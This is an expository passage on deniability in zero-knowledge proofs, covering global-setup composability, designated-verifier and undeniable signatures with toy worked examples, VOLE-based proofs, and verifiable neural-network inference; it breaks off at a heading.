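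The two-message protocol is deniable only off-line. Dodis, Shoup and Walfish (2008), in *Efficient Constructions of Composable Commitments and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describe a simple attack in which an outsider picks r and writes the first message privately. The verifier forwards this message to the prover and returns her reply to the outsider. The verifier does not know r and never saw the outsider's queries, so it could not have written the reply alone, and the outsider can be sure that the prover took part.

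### Unreplayability

Pass also proposes unreplayability, a weaker goal that protocols with a reference string can meet. Suppose a community accepts proofs only through an agreed class of protocols. The class is closed under unreplayability if receiving a proof through one of these protocols never enables anyone to prove something new through another.

According to Pass, a verifier cannot use the conversation to pass as a prover later if the protocol is an interactive proof of knowledge that is zero-knowledge in the standard sense and has negligible soundness error. A proof of knowledge convinces only if the prover knows a witness, and the verifier could not have learned one from a zero-knowledge conversation.

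Unreplayability stops a verifier from posing as the prover in a new run. The old transcript can still serve as evidence, because a judge outside the community may accept proofs in any form.

### Why universal composability misses the problem

Universal composability, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001, sets a much stricter standard than ordinary zero knowledge. It compares a protocol with an ideal process in which the parties give their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party. For zero knowledge, the prover gives the trusted party a statement and a witness, and the trusted party tells the verifier that the statement is true. The verifier receives no evidence it could show to anyone else. A protocol meets the standard if a simulator can imitate any attack on it within the ideal process so well that the environment, a program representing everything else on the network, cannot distinguish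 the ideal process from the real protocol.

A protocol that meets the standard may not be deniable, even though the ideal process is. Pass observed that some one-message proofs with a reference string meet the standard, although anyone can forward them.

The framework gives each run its own reference string, which the environment cannot obtain directly from the source. The simulator can then make up a string along with a trapdoor (a secret such as the generator's seed). In practice, a trusted party publishes one string for everyone. A verifier who forwards a proof relies on others using that string outside the original run, which the framework's security guarantee does not cover.

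Dodis and colleagues give an example in which the prover loses more than deniability. Suppose she also uses a service that reveals her secret to anyone who presents a valid one-message proof that she knows it. This service is harmless alongside the ideal process, because only she can produce such a proof and the trusted party never gives one to anyone. But if she replaces the trusted party with a one-message protocol that meets the standard, her verifier can present the proof to the service and obtain her secret.

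### Treating setup as global

*Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (Canetti, Dodis and colleagues, 2007) introduced generalized universal composability, a version of the framework in which every protocol and the environment can use the same setup. The setup also exists in the ideal process, so the simulator has to accept the published string and cannot choose its own. Any real party can therefore run the simulator, which makes the protocol as deniable as the ideal process it imitates. Dodis and colleagues later proved that for zero knowledge this includes on-line deniability.

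Canetti and colleagues proved that no two-party protocol can achieve even commitment under the new standard if the only setup is a global reference string. Suppose one did. When a dishonest committer sends her messages, the simulator must determine her bit and give it to the trusted party before she opens the commitment. It can use only her messages and public information. A dishonest receiver can therefore run the same simulator on an honest committer's messages and learn her bit early. In the ideal process, the receiver could only guess the bit and would be right half the time. The environment can detect the difference, so the protocol does not meet the standard.

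The argument applies to any setup that provides only public information, including a random oracle. It does not contradict Pass's two-message result, because his simulator needs to see the verifier's queries, and here the environment can make those queries privately, as the outsider did in the attack on his protocol.

### Secret keys that honest parties never collect

The setup must therefore give parties access to some private information. Canetti and colleagues propose two ways to do this. In key registration, each party registers a public key once with an authority, which ensures the party can obtain the matching secret key. In the augmented reference string model, the authority publishes one string and keeps a master secret. Any party may ask for a personal secret key, which the authority computes from the master secret and the party's name.

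The protocols for the augmented string never use the personal keys. Only a simulator needs them, so honest parties have no reason to request theirs. Dodis and colleagues explain that the security comes from the ability to obtain a key. A verifier could have obtained its key and forged the transcript, so having the transcript proves nothing, even if nobody ever requests a key.

Canetti and colleagues build commitments in which a party's personal key is the authority's signature on that party's name. To open a commitment, the committer proves that either the revealed value is correct or she knows the signature on the receiver's name. Someone with the receiver's key can therefore open a commitment to any value, while everyone else can open it only to the value they originally chose. They use these commitments to build protocols for practically any task, including zero-knowledge proofs. The protocols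 remain secure against attackers who take over parties during a run, and past runs remain deniable even if the master secret leaks later. An authority that acts dishonestly before or during a run can break the protocols.

This deniability requires a plausible opportunity to get the key. Canetti and colleagues suggest that something like a post office could hand out keys. They call a run plausibly deniable when the resources needed to simulate it are readily available. If the authority published the string and then closed, the setup would amount to an ordinary reference string. Dodis and colleagues think that only deniability and related properties would be lost. A judge who knew that the authority had never issued keys would have good reason to doubt that the verifier forged its transcript.

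### Later work on global random oracles

Dodis and colleagues reduced a zero-knowledge proof to two messages by adding a random oracle to the augmented string. Their simulator does not program the oracle or see anyone's queries, so an outsider gains nothing by writing the verifier's message in private.

They also showed that one message is not enough if an attacker can take over the parties and obtain their keys. The standard would require that anyone with the prover's key could extract her witness from a genuine message, and that anyone with the verifier's key could fake a message without the witness. An attacker who later obtained the prover's key could therefore test whether a message was genuine by trying to extract a witness from it.

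Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on an authority by giving the simulator limited privileges over a global oracle. With an observable oracle, the simulator receives a list of relevant queries that outsiders made. This makes commitments possible, though *GUC-Secure Commitments via Random Oracles* (2022) proves that one message to commit and one to open are not enough. Some versions also allow programming the oracle's output on inputs that nobody has queried yet. With a strict oracle, which allows neither observation nor programming, cryptographers can prove ordinary signatures and public-key encryption secure, but the impossibility result for commitments still holds.

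The relaxed oracles help show that protocols remain secure when combined, but they are less suited to deniability. With a real hash function, nobody can look up outsiders' queries or set the outputs, so a verifier cannot run a simulator that needs to do either. An outsider who hashes in private can again obtain a reply that the verifier could not have forged.

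## Proofs addressed to one named verifier

Nobody can check an undeniable signature without the signer's help. Chaum and van Antwerpen (1990), in *Undeniable Signatures*, proposed such signatures for sensitive personal and commercial commitments, where freely circulating certified copies would invite blackmail or industrial espionage. The recipient can hold the signer to her commitment, but can convince others that the signature is valid only if she agrees to confirm it. A software company could sign its programs to show that they are free of viruses, and confirm the signatures only for paying customers.

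The scheme uses the same kind of group as Schnorr's protocol. In a toy group with p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2, suppose the signer, Alice, has secret key xA = 7 and public key yA = 13. Her signature on a message m is s = m^xA mod p, so for m = 3 it is 3^7 mod 23 = 2. To check it, Bob picks random numbers a and b and sends s^a·yA^b mod p. Alice raises this to the power 1/xA mod q, which is 8 because 7·8 = 56 ≡ 1 modulo 11. Bob accepts if her answer equals m^a·g^b mod p. With a = 2 and b = 3, he sends 4·12 = 48 ≡ 2 (mod 23) and receives 2^8 = 256 ≡ 3 (mod 23). He accepts because 3^2·2^3 = 72 is also 3 modulo 23.

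Each challenge fits q different pairs (a, b), and if s is wrong, each pair requires a different answer, so Alice passes with probability at most 1/q, even with unlimited computing power. A failed check could also mean that she is spoiling her answers to disown a valid signature. Bob then sends a second challenge and tests whether the two answers are consistent, which she can cheat with probability at most 1/q. Two failed checks with consistent answers show that the signature is false, whereas a failed run of Schnorr's protocol does not show that the prover lacks the secret. Alice can refuse to answer, but if she answers, she cannot disown her own signature.

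The signer, Alice, controls when someone checks an undeniable signature, but not who learns the result. Several people can secretly take part through the verifier, Bob, and choose the challenge jointly, so that one answer convinces them all. Chaum (1991), in *Some Weaknesses of "Weaknesses of Undeniable Signatures"*, replied that these conspirators can deceive one another with forged answers. The scheme also stops working if Alice is unavailable. According to El Aimani (2016), in *The Joint Signature and Encryption Revisited*, cryptographers solved that problem with designated confirmers, who confirm or deny signatures on the signer's behalf. However, a confirmer has the same difficulty knowing who learns the result.

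### "Or I know Bob's secret key"

In *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996), Alice proves to Bob that "the statement is true, or I know Bob's secret key", rather than proving the statement alone. Bob knows that he did not make the proof himself and believes that nobody else has his key, so he concludes that the statement is true. A third party, Cindy, cannot conclude this even if Bob tells her all his secrets, because he could have made the proof using his key.

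People who share a secret key already have something similar for messages. If Alice attaches to her message a code that only she and Bob can compute, Bob knows that the message came from her, but he can't use the code to convince anyone else because he could have computed it himself. Jakobsson and colleagues extended this idea to proofs, and Alice needs to send only one message. Bob's previously published public key serves the same purpose as the verifier's opening message in Pass's two-message protocol.

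The construction needs a trapdoor commitment, which binds everyone except the person who holds a secret. Let Bob's secret key be xB = 3 and his public key yB = 2^3 = 8. Alice commits to a number w by picking a random r and computing c = g^w·yB^r mod p. With w = 2 and r = 5, this is 4·16 = 64, which reduces to 18 modulo 23. She opens the commitment by revealing w and r. Until then, c reveals nothing about w, because every possible w has some r that produces 18.

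Bob can open the same commitment to any number. Written as a power of g, c has exponent w + 3r = 17, which reduces to 6 modulo 11. If he wants w = 7, he solves 7 + 3r = 6 and gets r = 7. This opening passes the check, since 2^7·8^7 reduces to 13·12 = 156, which reduces to 18. Alice cannot do this without his key, because anyone with two openings can calculate the key from them. Here the key is (2 − 7)/(7 − 5), which is 3 modulo 11.

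Trapdoor commitments also work in a live exchange. Chaum (1990), in *Zero-knowledge undeniable signatures (extended abstract)*, replaced the original checking procedure with zero-knowledge versions. In the version Jakobsson and colleagues use, Bob sends m^a·g^b, Alice commits to that value raised to the power xA, Bob reveals a and b, and Alice opens her commitment. If Bob holds the commitment's trapdoor, he can play Alice's part with Cindy. He commits to an arbitrary value, waits for Cindy to reveal a and b, and opens the commitment to s^a·yA^b, which he can calculate without Alice's secret key.

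### The one-message scheme

Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob, and only Bob, that s is her signature on m.

1. She picks random numbers w, r and t between 0 and q − 1.
2. She computes c = g^w·yB^r, G = g^t and M = m^t, all modulo p.
3. She hashes these three values to get h = H(c, G, M), a number between 0 and q − 1.
4. She computes d = t + xA·(h + w) mod q and sends Bob (w, r, G, M, d) along with m and s.

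Bob recomputes c and h, then accepts if G·yA^(h+w) = g^d and M·s^(h+w) = m^d modulo p. In effect, Alice runs Schnorr's protocol twice, once with base g and once with base m, using the same random t and the same challenge h + w. This shows that the same secret exponent produced both yA and s. If s is false, she can answer at most one challenge for each choice of G and M. The hash covers her commitment to w, so she has to fix w before she learns h and cannot control their sum.

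Bob can forge a proof by choosing the challenge, β, in advance. He picks d, α and β at random, computes c = g^α, G = g^d·yA^(−β) and M = m^d·s^(−β), and hashes them to get h. He then sets w = β − h and uses his private key xB to open c to w, with r = (α − w)/xB mod q.

The table shows Alice proving her true signature, s = 2, and Bob forging a proof for the false signature s = 4 on the same message, m = 3. The hash values are made up for the example.

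| | Alice, s = 2 | Bob, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | w = 2, r = 5, t = 4 | d = 5, α = 6, β = 4 |
| c, G, M | 18, 16, 12 | 18, 12, 12 |
| Hash h | 5 | 8 |
| Calculated last | d = 9, using xA = 7 | w = 7 and r = 7, using xB = 3 |
| Challenge h + w mod 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Both sides of the first check | 6 | 9 |
| Both sides of the second check | 18 | 13 |

Bob can also forge proofs for true signatures. For s = 2 there are 1,331 valid proofs in the toy group, and both Alice's method and Bob's produce each of them with the same probability. Bob's forgery always succeeds on the first attempt. Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch (2003), in *An Efficient Strong Designated Verifier Signature Scheme*, point out that it needs no rewinding and works with challenges of any length.

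The proof is deniable, but the signature it confirms still binds Alice. Jakobsson and colleagues therefore recommend the scheme for contracts, since others can verify the signature if she agrees. A court that can compel her to answer challenges could find out whether s is her signature. If she shows that s = 4 is not her signature, the accompanying proof becomes evidence against Bob, because making it required his key.

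### Mistakes in the original scheme

Saeednia and colleagues found that the hash leaves out both m and s, the same kind of omission that later affected Bulletproofs. Cindy can intercept Alice's proof and attach it to another message, m′, by solving the second check for a signature that fits, s′ = (m′^d/M)^(1/(h+w)). For m′ = 4, she calculates 4^9/12, which reduces to 3, and then 3^(1/7) = 3^8, which reduces to 6. Alice's real signature on 4 would be 8, but Bob accepts 6 because Cindy has not changed any of the hash's inputs.

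Their repair is to add s to the hash. Cindy could still pick s′ first and solve for m′, but in practice m is the hash of a document, so she would have to find a document that hashes to m′. In the same year, *An Attack on Not-interactive Designated Verifier Proofs for Undeniable Signatures* (Wang, 2003) showed that a dishonest signer could also make Bob accept an invalid signature, and gave two countermeasures. *Designated Verifier Signature Schemes* (Lipmaa, Wang and Bao, 2005) showed that the signer could abuse the procedure for disavowing signatures as well. These attacks affect what Bob can safely believe, but not his ability to forge.

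### Bob has to know his own key

Alice's proof to Bob is worthless to Cindy only if Bob could have forged it using his secret key. If he can convince her that he does not know that key, she learns from the proof that the statement is true. Jakobsson and colleagues describe two ways he could do this.

Bob can create a public key without having the matching secret key. For example, he hashes a sentence, uses the result as his public key, and shows Cindy the sentence. If she believes that nobody can produce such a sentence and also know the secret key, she concludes that Bob could not have forged the proof. Alice can prevent this by making Bob prove that he knows his secret key before she proves anything to him. She can also encrypt her proof so that anyone who can decrypt it can also forge one.

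Alternatively, Bob and Cindy can generate the key together and each keep a share. If Bob's share is 5 and Cindy's is 9, the secret key is 14, which reduces to 3, but neither of them knows it. Asking Bob to prove that he knows the key does not help, because he and Cindy can answer together. In Schnorr's protocol, each would respond using their own share, and Bob would send the sum. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest that Bob should give this proof when he registers his key, while he can communicate only with the registration authority. Or he could give the secret key to the authority, which he must then trust not to leak or use it. A device that holds Bob's key but does not allow forging with it causes the same difficulty.

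Dodis, Katz and colleagues (2009), in *Composability and On-Line Deniability of Authentication*, adopt the stricter remedy. Their model includes an authority that knows every party's secret key, even those of dishonest parties, and they prove that their deniable protocols require it. Some applications can use a weaker remedy. A company can let many employees share one key, since it has its own reason to keep competitors out of the group. Key sharing is a greater risk for a software vendor, because ten customers who share a key can pay for one confirmation and all be convinced by it.

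### What Cindy is supposed to believe

Jakobsson and colleagues assume that Cindy does not trust Bob when he says he didn't make the proof. If she did, they argue, she could take his word for the statement itself and would not need a proof.

Jakobsson and colleagues also exclude two attacks. In the suicide attack, Bob gives Cindy all his secret data and destroys himself. If Alice then sends a proof addressed to Bob, it convinces Cindy, because she knows that she did not forge it and that Bob no longer can. In the demon attack, Cindy locks Bob up, cuts him off from everyone else, and makes him perform certain calculations and prove that he did them correctly, so he has no chance to forge anything. Jakobsson and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that Bob can still access his data, calculate and communicate freely. They also say that an attacker with total control over him has already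 achieved her goal.

That is less reassuring in one of their examples, where an armed coercer wants a voter to prove how he voted. The proof protects the voter if the coercer arrives later and demands to see it, but a coercer who held him captive from before the proof arrived would be carrying out the demon attack.

### Hiding the proof from everyone else

Cindy may have good reason to think Bob didn't forge a proof. Bob may be known for his honesty, or she may have intercepted the proof before it reached him. Saeednia and colleagues give the example of companies that send signed offers to a public institution. A competitor who copies an offer on its way there can be sure the institution didn't forge it, which leaves the company as the only possible author.

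A strong designated-verifier proof prevents anyone except Bob from recognising the proof as valid. In Jakobsson and colleagues' version, Alice encrypts the proof with Bob's public key, using randomised encryption whose output looks like random data. Anybody could have produced such data, so an intercepted copy is not evidence of anything. An honest Bob will not decrypt it for others.

Saeednia and colleagues get the same result without encryption by requiring Bob's secret key, xB, for verification. Alice picks random numbers k and t, computes c = yB^k, hashes it with the message to get r = H(m, c), and calculates s = k/t − r·xA mod q. The signature is (r, s, t). Anyone can use it to compute g^s·yA^r, which equals g^(k/t), but recovering c requires raising that value to the power t·xB. At the key sizes they compared, the signature was 480 bits, against 2,368 for the 1996 scheme before encryption.

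However, anyone who knows g^(xA·xB) can also produce signatures in their scheme, and either Alice or Bob can calculate that number and share it without revealing a secret key. Lipmaa and colleagues identified this kind of problem in several schemes and introduced a requirement called non-delegatability. Li, Lipmaa and Pei define it in *On Delegatability of Four Designated Verifier Signatures* as the requirement that neither the signer nor the verifier can delegate signing to a third party without revealing their secret keys, and they show that four more schemes fail to meet it. If signing can be delegated, Bob learns only that Alice or someone she authorised signed, which may not be enough in an election.

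Later authors split the strong scheme into two properties. *On SDVS Sender Privacy In The Multi-Party Setting* (van Wier, 2021) describes them as non-transferability, meaning that Bob can forge signatures, and sender privacy, meaning that outsiders cannot tell who signed. The usual test of sender privacy gives an attacker a signature from one of two senders, and a scheme passes if the attacker guesses the right one with a probability only negligibly above one half. Van Wier extends the test to many parties. An attacker may need to see signatures that the suspects addressed to other people, which it cannot always produce itself.

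Recent work has mostly aimed at schemes that would resist attacks by quantum computers. A quantum computer could calculate xB from yB, which would let Alice cheat Bob and let anyone forge proofs addressed to him. *LaSDVS* (Poddar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) bases a strong scheme on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Certain search problems on lattices appear to be hard even for quantum computers. The scheme's signatures grow with n·log q, where n is the security parameter, while those of earlier lattice schemes grow with n². With n = 512 and a 30-bit q, that would make them about 17 times smaller, ignoring constant factors. The scheme is also non-delegatable. Only one earlier lattice scheme, from 2024, had achieved this, and its keys and signatures were too large for practical use. *A Compact Post-quantum Strong Designated Verifier Signature Scheme from Isogenies* (2025)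 instead uses isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves.

The 1996 method is still in use. *Withdrawability in Fiat-Shamir with aborts constructions* (2026) starts from a signature that anyone can check and that either the signer or the verifier could have made. The signer encrypts it under a fresh random key, then encrypts that key once for the verifier and once for herself, so she can confirm the signature later without having stored anything.

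### Designating a verifier for someone else's signature

In all these schemes, the signer chooses the verifier. Often the person who wants privacy is someone else, such as a graduate whose university signed her diploma. A universal designated-verifier signature lets anyone who holds an ordinary signature convert it into a proof for one chosen verifier, without the signer's secret key. Steinfeld, Wang and Pieprzyk adapted this method to Schnorr and RSA signatures in *Efficient Extension of Standard Schnorr/RSA Signatures into Universal Designated-Verifier Signatures*. Zhang, Furukawa and Imai (2005) explain that the conversion protects the holder against verifiers who pass signatures on.

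The toy Schnorr signature on the text m = 4 shows how such a conversion can work. Its commitment is 9 and its response is 4, and the hash gives the challenge 3. The holder reveals the commitment but keeps the response secret. Anyone can calculate 9·13^3, which reduces to 16, and a valid response is the exponent that turns 2 into 16. The holder then proves to Bob that she knows either this exponent or his secret key. Bob could have picked any commitment and made the same kind of proof with his secret key, so what he receives would not convince anyone else. The holder still has an ordinary signature that she can show to the next verifier.

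In *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs*, Babel and Sedlmeir (2023) propose designated-verifier proofs for digital identity wallets, the phone apps in which people keep official certificates. With these proofs, a thief who steals a customer's details from a company that has checked them gets no proof that the details are genuine.

### Several named verifiers

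Alice can always send a separate proof to each verifier. Jakobsson and colleagues also describe a single proof for a whole group, which uses the product of the members' public keys in place of Bob's public key. If Bob's secret key is 3 and Rachel's is 5, their public keys are 8 and 9. The product is 72, which reduces to 3, and the matching secret key is 3 + 5 = 8. Bob and Rachel can cooperate to forge a proof without revealing their secret keys to each other, so such a proof should not convince an outsider.

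In *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures*, Damgård, Haagh and colleagues show how a signature meant for several verifiers can expose a whistleblower. Sophia, a government official, sends a signed message to three reporters, Robert, Rachel and Rebekah, saying that her colleague Aaron took a bribe. Robert and Rebekah show Aaron the signature. Aaron knows that Rachel was working undercover and unreachable the whole time, so she could not have helped forge it. If all three reporters have to cooperate to forge a signature, Aaron can conclude that this one is genuine and that Sophia reported him.

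Damgård and colleagues therefore require that any subset of the verifiers can forge a signature that convinces outsiders, even outsiders who have the forgers' keys. Letting one reporter forge alone isn't enough, because his forgery must fail verification under the other reporters' keys, or he could deceive his colleagues. Two reporters could then prove a signature genuine by showing that it passes verification under both their keys. Damgård and colleagues also require consistency, so that a dishonest Sophia cannot embarrass Robert by sending him a signature that he accepts and the others reject.

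These requirements make signatures longer. Someone with all the keys can encode a list of reporters in a signature by forging it with the keys of those on the list. A recipient who also has all the keys can recover the list by checking whether the signature verifies for each reporter. With three reporters there are eight possible lists, so the signature must be at least three bits long. In general, it needs at least one bit per verifier.

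In one construction, Sophia makes a separate signature for each reporter and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures are either all real or all fake. Proving that all are real would guarantee consistency, but Robert and Rebekah could then not forge without Rachel. With the either-or proof, they can forge signatures that pass under their own keys, add a dummy for Rachel that looks real to anyone without her key, and truthfully prove that all the signatures are fake.

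Coercion can still defeat the scheme. Aaron can get the signature from Robert and Rebekah, keep them from contacting Rachel, and then force her to hand over her key. If the signature verifies under her key, Robert and Rebekah did not forge it. She cannot give him a false key if he has other signatures from Sophia that he knows are genuine and can test the key on them. Damgård and colleagues conclude that no scheme can both resist this attack and stop the reporters from deceiving one another.

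A scheme can be called "designated verifier" without providing deniability. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) requires any two honest verifiers to reach the same conclusion about a signature and treats a sender's later denial as an attack. It aims to prevent such denials even when the attacker has unlimited computing power and controls up to half of the recipients.

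### Evidence that one of two people made it

Dodis and colleagues object that designated-verifier proofs incriminate the sender and receiver jointly, because a valid proof in the 1996 scheme shows that someone with the sender's or the receiver's key made it. They want a deniable protocol to implicate neither party.

What an outsider learns from knowing that Alice or Bob made the proof depends on who presents it. If Bob shows it to Cindy, she learns nothing from this, because Bob could have made one at any time. Alice could have too, if the statement is true. But if the proof comes from an eavesdropper or from a thief who broke into Bob's computer, it shows that at least one of Alice and Bob was involved, and further evidence may rule out one of them.

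Strong schemes resolve the objection as far as eavesdroppers are concerned. In Saeednia and colleagues' scheme, outsiders cannot distinguish a signature from three random numbers, so they cannot even conclude that it came from Alice or Bob. Anyone who obtains Bob's secret key can check the signature and draw that conclusion. Bob can also enable Cindy to draw it without giving up his key, by proving to her that the signature passes his check.

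Fully protecting both parties is hard. The standard set by Dodis and colleagues also covers outsiders who take part during the run. They proved that no protocol based on registered public keys can meet this standard if an attacker can take over parties at any time, even if the parties reliably erase their old data. Some of these protocols do meet it if the attacker has to choose its victims before the protocol starts.

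## Proofs that can be checked only with the verifier's secret

Some fast proof systems convince only one verifier, as a side effect of being designed for speed rather than privacy. The verifier uses a secret number to detect cheating, and the arithmetic can be simple because the prover never learns it. In *Sok*, a survey of these systems, Baum, Dittmer and colleagues (2023) count the restriction to one verifier as a possible drawback because it makes proving one statement to many people or in public harder.

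The systems use vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), a procedure that gives two parties related random numbers while hiding each party's numbers from the other. For each value, the prover receives x and M, and the verifier receives K = M + x·Δ. The verifier keeps Δ secret and uses the same Δ for every value.

### A commitment that the verifier can forge

Suppose the parties calculate modulo 11, with x = 4, M = 3 and Δ = 7. Then K = 3 + 4·7 = 31, which reduces to 9. The prover is now committed to 4. To reveal it, she sends 4 and 3, and the verifier checks that they give 9.

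To claim that x was 5, the prover would need a new M that satisfies M + 5·7 = 9 modulo 11. The answer is M = 7, but she can't calculate it without Δ and K. If she did find it, she could work out the verifier's secret Δ from her two openings, since (3 − 7)/(5 − 4) = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Changing x is therefore as hard as guessing Δ. She has a 1 in 11 chance here, and a 1 in 2^128 chance if the numbers have 128 bits.

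The verifier knows Δ and K, so it can compute the M that fits any x. For x = 5 it computes 9 − 5·7 = −26, which reduces to 7. The forged opening (5, 7) passes the same check as the real opening (4, 3).

The setup gives the prover a random x, but she can turn it into a commitment to a value of her choice. If x is 4 and she wants to commit to 6, she sends the difference, 6 − 4 = 2, and the verifier adds 2·7 to K. The new K is 23, which reduces to 1, as does 3 + 6·7 = 45. The difference doesn't reveal the 6, because the verifier doesn't know x.

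### From commitments to proofs

To prove that a computation is correct, the prover commits to her secret inputs and the intermediate results. Multiplications need a check, but additions need no messages because each party can add its own numbers.

*Line-Point Zero Knowledge and Its Applications*, by Dittmer, Ishai and Ostrovsky, represents each of the prover's numbers as a line that the verifier sees at only one random point. The line for x is M + x·t, and K is its value at that point, t = Δ. Multiplying the lines for x and y gives a quadratic whose t² coefficient is xy, so the verifier can test a claimed product z.

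Let y = 2 with M = 5 and K = 8, and let z = 8 with M = 6 and K = 7. The verifier multiplies the K values for x and y and subtracts Δ times the K value for z, which gives 9·8 − 7·7 = 23, or 1 modulo 11. In terms of the prover's numbers, with a subscript marking the value each M belongs to, the same quantity is

M_x·M_y + (x·M_y + y·M_x − M_z)·Δ + (xy − z)·Δ².

The last term is zero if z = xy. The prover then sends the other two coefficients, 15 and 20, which reduce to 4 and 9, and the verifier checks that 4 + 9·7 = 67 also reduces to 1. If z is wrong, any coefficients she sends will pass for at most two values of Δ. In practice, she first masks the coefficients with spare random numbers from the setup, so they reveal nothing about x or y. The parties can also combine the checks for many multiplications into one.

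The verifier can forge this step too. It picks the second coefficient at random, say 5, and solves for the first, 1 − 5·7 = −34, which reduces to 10. The pair (10, 5) passes whether or not z is the true product, and after masking, real and forged pairs have the same distribution. The verifier can also simulate both parties in the setup, since the prover's only contribution is random numbers. An honest verifier could therefore have produced the whole record alone, without rewinding or guessing.

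The method is fast because both parties mostly add and multiply small numbers. In one system the survey describes, evaluating the encryption function AES inside a proof takes about 50 times as long as running it as an ordinary program. The method also uses little memory. The setup relies on learning parity with noise, the problem of solving linear equations when some of the answers are wrong. Researchers believe this problem is hard even for quantum computers. The main drawback is the amount of communication. The prover usually sends at least one number per multiplication, so the data sent and the verifier's work both grow with the size of the computation.

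### Private checking does not guarantee deniability

A proof can be deniable even if anyone can check it. Schnorr's equation uses only public values, yet the transcript (13, 3, 6) is not evidence that the prover took part. A proof that only the verifier can check may fail to be deniable, because the verifier can reveal its secret to a judge. Deniability then depends on whether the verifier could have made up the prover's messages.

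The verifier could not have fabricated the prover's messages if she had signed them. In one type of setup, the verifier sends Δ in encrypted form, and the prover calculates an encrypted K from it without being able to read either number. If she signs this exchange and all her later messages, the verifier can give the judge its decryption key, and the judge can recover Δ and K and repeat the check. The prover can then no longer deny that she took part. The judge also has reason to believe the statement, provided he trusts that the verifier did not tell her Δ during the run. If it did, the two could have produced a signed proof of a false statement.

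If she signs only her later messages, her signature shows that she took part but not whether she passed. The verifier can claim that K was 9, in which case her signed opening (4, 3) passes, or that K was 2, in which case it fails.

A trusted third party that hands out the numbers can also turn the record into evidence, depending on what it certifies. If it certifies only the verifier's numbers, Δ = 7 and K = 9, the forged opening (5, 7) still passes. If it also records the prover's pair, (4, 3), a judge who consults that record will see that the forgery doesn't match. With large numbers, the verifier has almost no chance of guessing the prover's pair.

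Deniability also requires the verifier to know Δ, just as Bob had to know his own secret key in the 1996 designated-verifier scheme. If someone else chose Δ and gave the verifier only its encryption, the verifier could not calculate the forged openings.

### VOLE-in-the-head

A proof becomes publicly checkable if the verifier can safely reveal Δ. Baum, Braun and colleagues make this possible in *Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and Post-Quantum Signatures From VOLE-in-the-Head* by having the prover create the related numbers herself and the verifier choose Δ at the end.

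Suppose Δ can be 1, 2 or 3, and the parties again calculate modulo 11.

1. The prover picks three random numbers, t₁ = 6, t₂ = 3 and t₃ = 6, and commits to each separately.
2. She calculates x = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ = 15, which reduces to 4, and M = −(t₁ + 2t₂ + 3t₃) = −30, which reduces to 3.
3. She completes the rest of the proof using these values.
4. The verifier announces Δ, say 3. She opens every commitment except the third.
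5. The verifier calculates K = (3 − 1)·t₁ + (3 − 2)·t₂ = 15, which reduces to 4.

This is the K that the verifier needs, since M + x·Δ = 3 + 4·3 = 15. The verifier doesn't need the missing t₃, because it would be multiplied by 3 − 3 = 0. But x stays hidden, because t₃ could be any number. The prover can reveal Δ's effect to everyone at this stage because she has already sent everything she might have wanted to change.

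She would still have a 1 in 3 chance of guessing Δ in advance. Real protocols use more possible values of Δ and many copies, and check that the copies agree. Sixteen copies with 256 possible values each would reduce the chance of guessing them all to 2^(−128).

All the verifier's messages are now random coin tosses, so the prover can use the Fiat–Shamir transform to replace them with hashes and produce a single message that anyone can check. The table shows how much data the prover sends per multiplication when a cheating prover has at most a 2^(−128) chance of success. Limbo is an earlier publicly checkable system in which the prover simulates a computation shared among several parties.

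| System | Who can check | Bits per multiplication of single bits | Numbers per multiplication of 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VOLE | One verifier | 1 | 1 |
| VOLE-in-the-head | Anyone | 16 | 3 |
| Limbo | Anyone | 42 | 40 |

Baum, Braun and colleagues also use the method to build FAEST, a signature scheme based on AES. Its signatures are 5.6 to 6.6 kilobytes, compared with 7.9 for the smallest version of SPHINCS+, an established scheme based on hash functions. Signing is 8 to 40 times faster, but verification is slower.

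VOLE-in-the-head is not deniable, even when the parties run it interactively. The verifier chooses Δ after seeing the prover's commitments, so it can compute Δ by hashing them and keep the transcript as evidence. In ordinary VOLE proofs, the setup fixes Δ before the prover sends anything about her statement, much as Goldreich and Kahan's verifier commits to its choice of edges first. The verifier can still hash to get its other challenges, but this doesn't make the transcript evidence, because someone who knows Δ can forge an answer to any of them.

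Proofs for several verifiers at once lie between these two designs. *Dishonest Majority Multi-Verifier Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Any Constant Fraction of Corrupted Verifiers*, by Escudero, Polychroniadou and colleagues, describes one such protocol. It remains secure even if most verifiers are dishonest, as long as the dishonest fraction stays below a limit fixed in advance.

### Proving what a neural network computed

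Companies usually keep their AI models' weights secret, so customers can't rerun a model to check where a reply came from. A company can instead publish a commitment to the weights and prove that the committed model produced the reply.

VOLE-based systems seemed well suited to this because neural networks involve so many multiplications. Weng, Yang and colleagues designed one, *Mystique*, for large networks. Proving each multiplication separately would still require too much communication, since multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications and the prover would have to send a number for each. Instead, the parties can check a claimed product C = A·B by testing whether (uA)·(Bv) equals uCv, where u and v are random vectors chosen after the prover has committed to the matrices. Since u and v are public, each party can calculate its share of uA, Bv and uCv without exchanging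 messages, which leaves only 1,000 multiplications of secret numbers to prove. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists a more efficient proof of matrix multiplication among Mystique's main contributions.

Neural networks also use functions that aren't built from additions and multiplications, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. To prove these steps, the prover has to convert numbers to bits and then back. On ResNet-101, an image-recognition network, such functions took Mystique about 8 minutes per image, more than 80% of its running time. A successor presented in 2024 focused on this bottleneck.

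Publicly checkable systems have since become much faster. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports one-message proofs of language-model inference that are nearly 279 times faster than the 2024 successor to Mystique. Some researchers accept weaker guarantees in exchange for speed. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that reuses computations already needed to keep a customer's data private. It runs about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof on one pass through Llama-2-7B.

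### FlashProve

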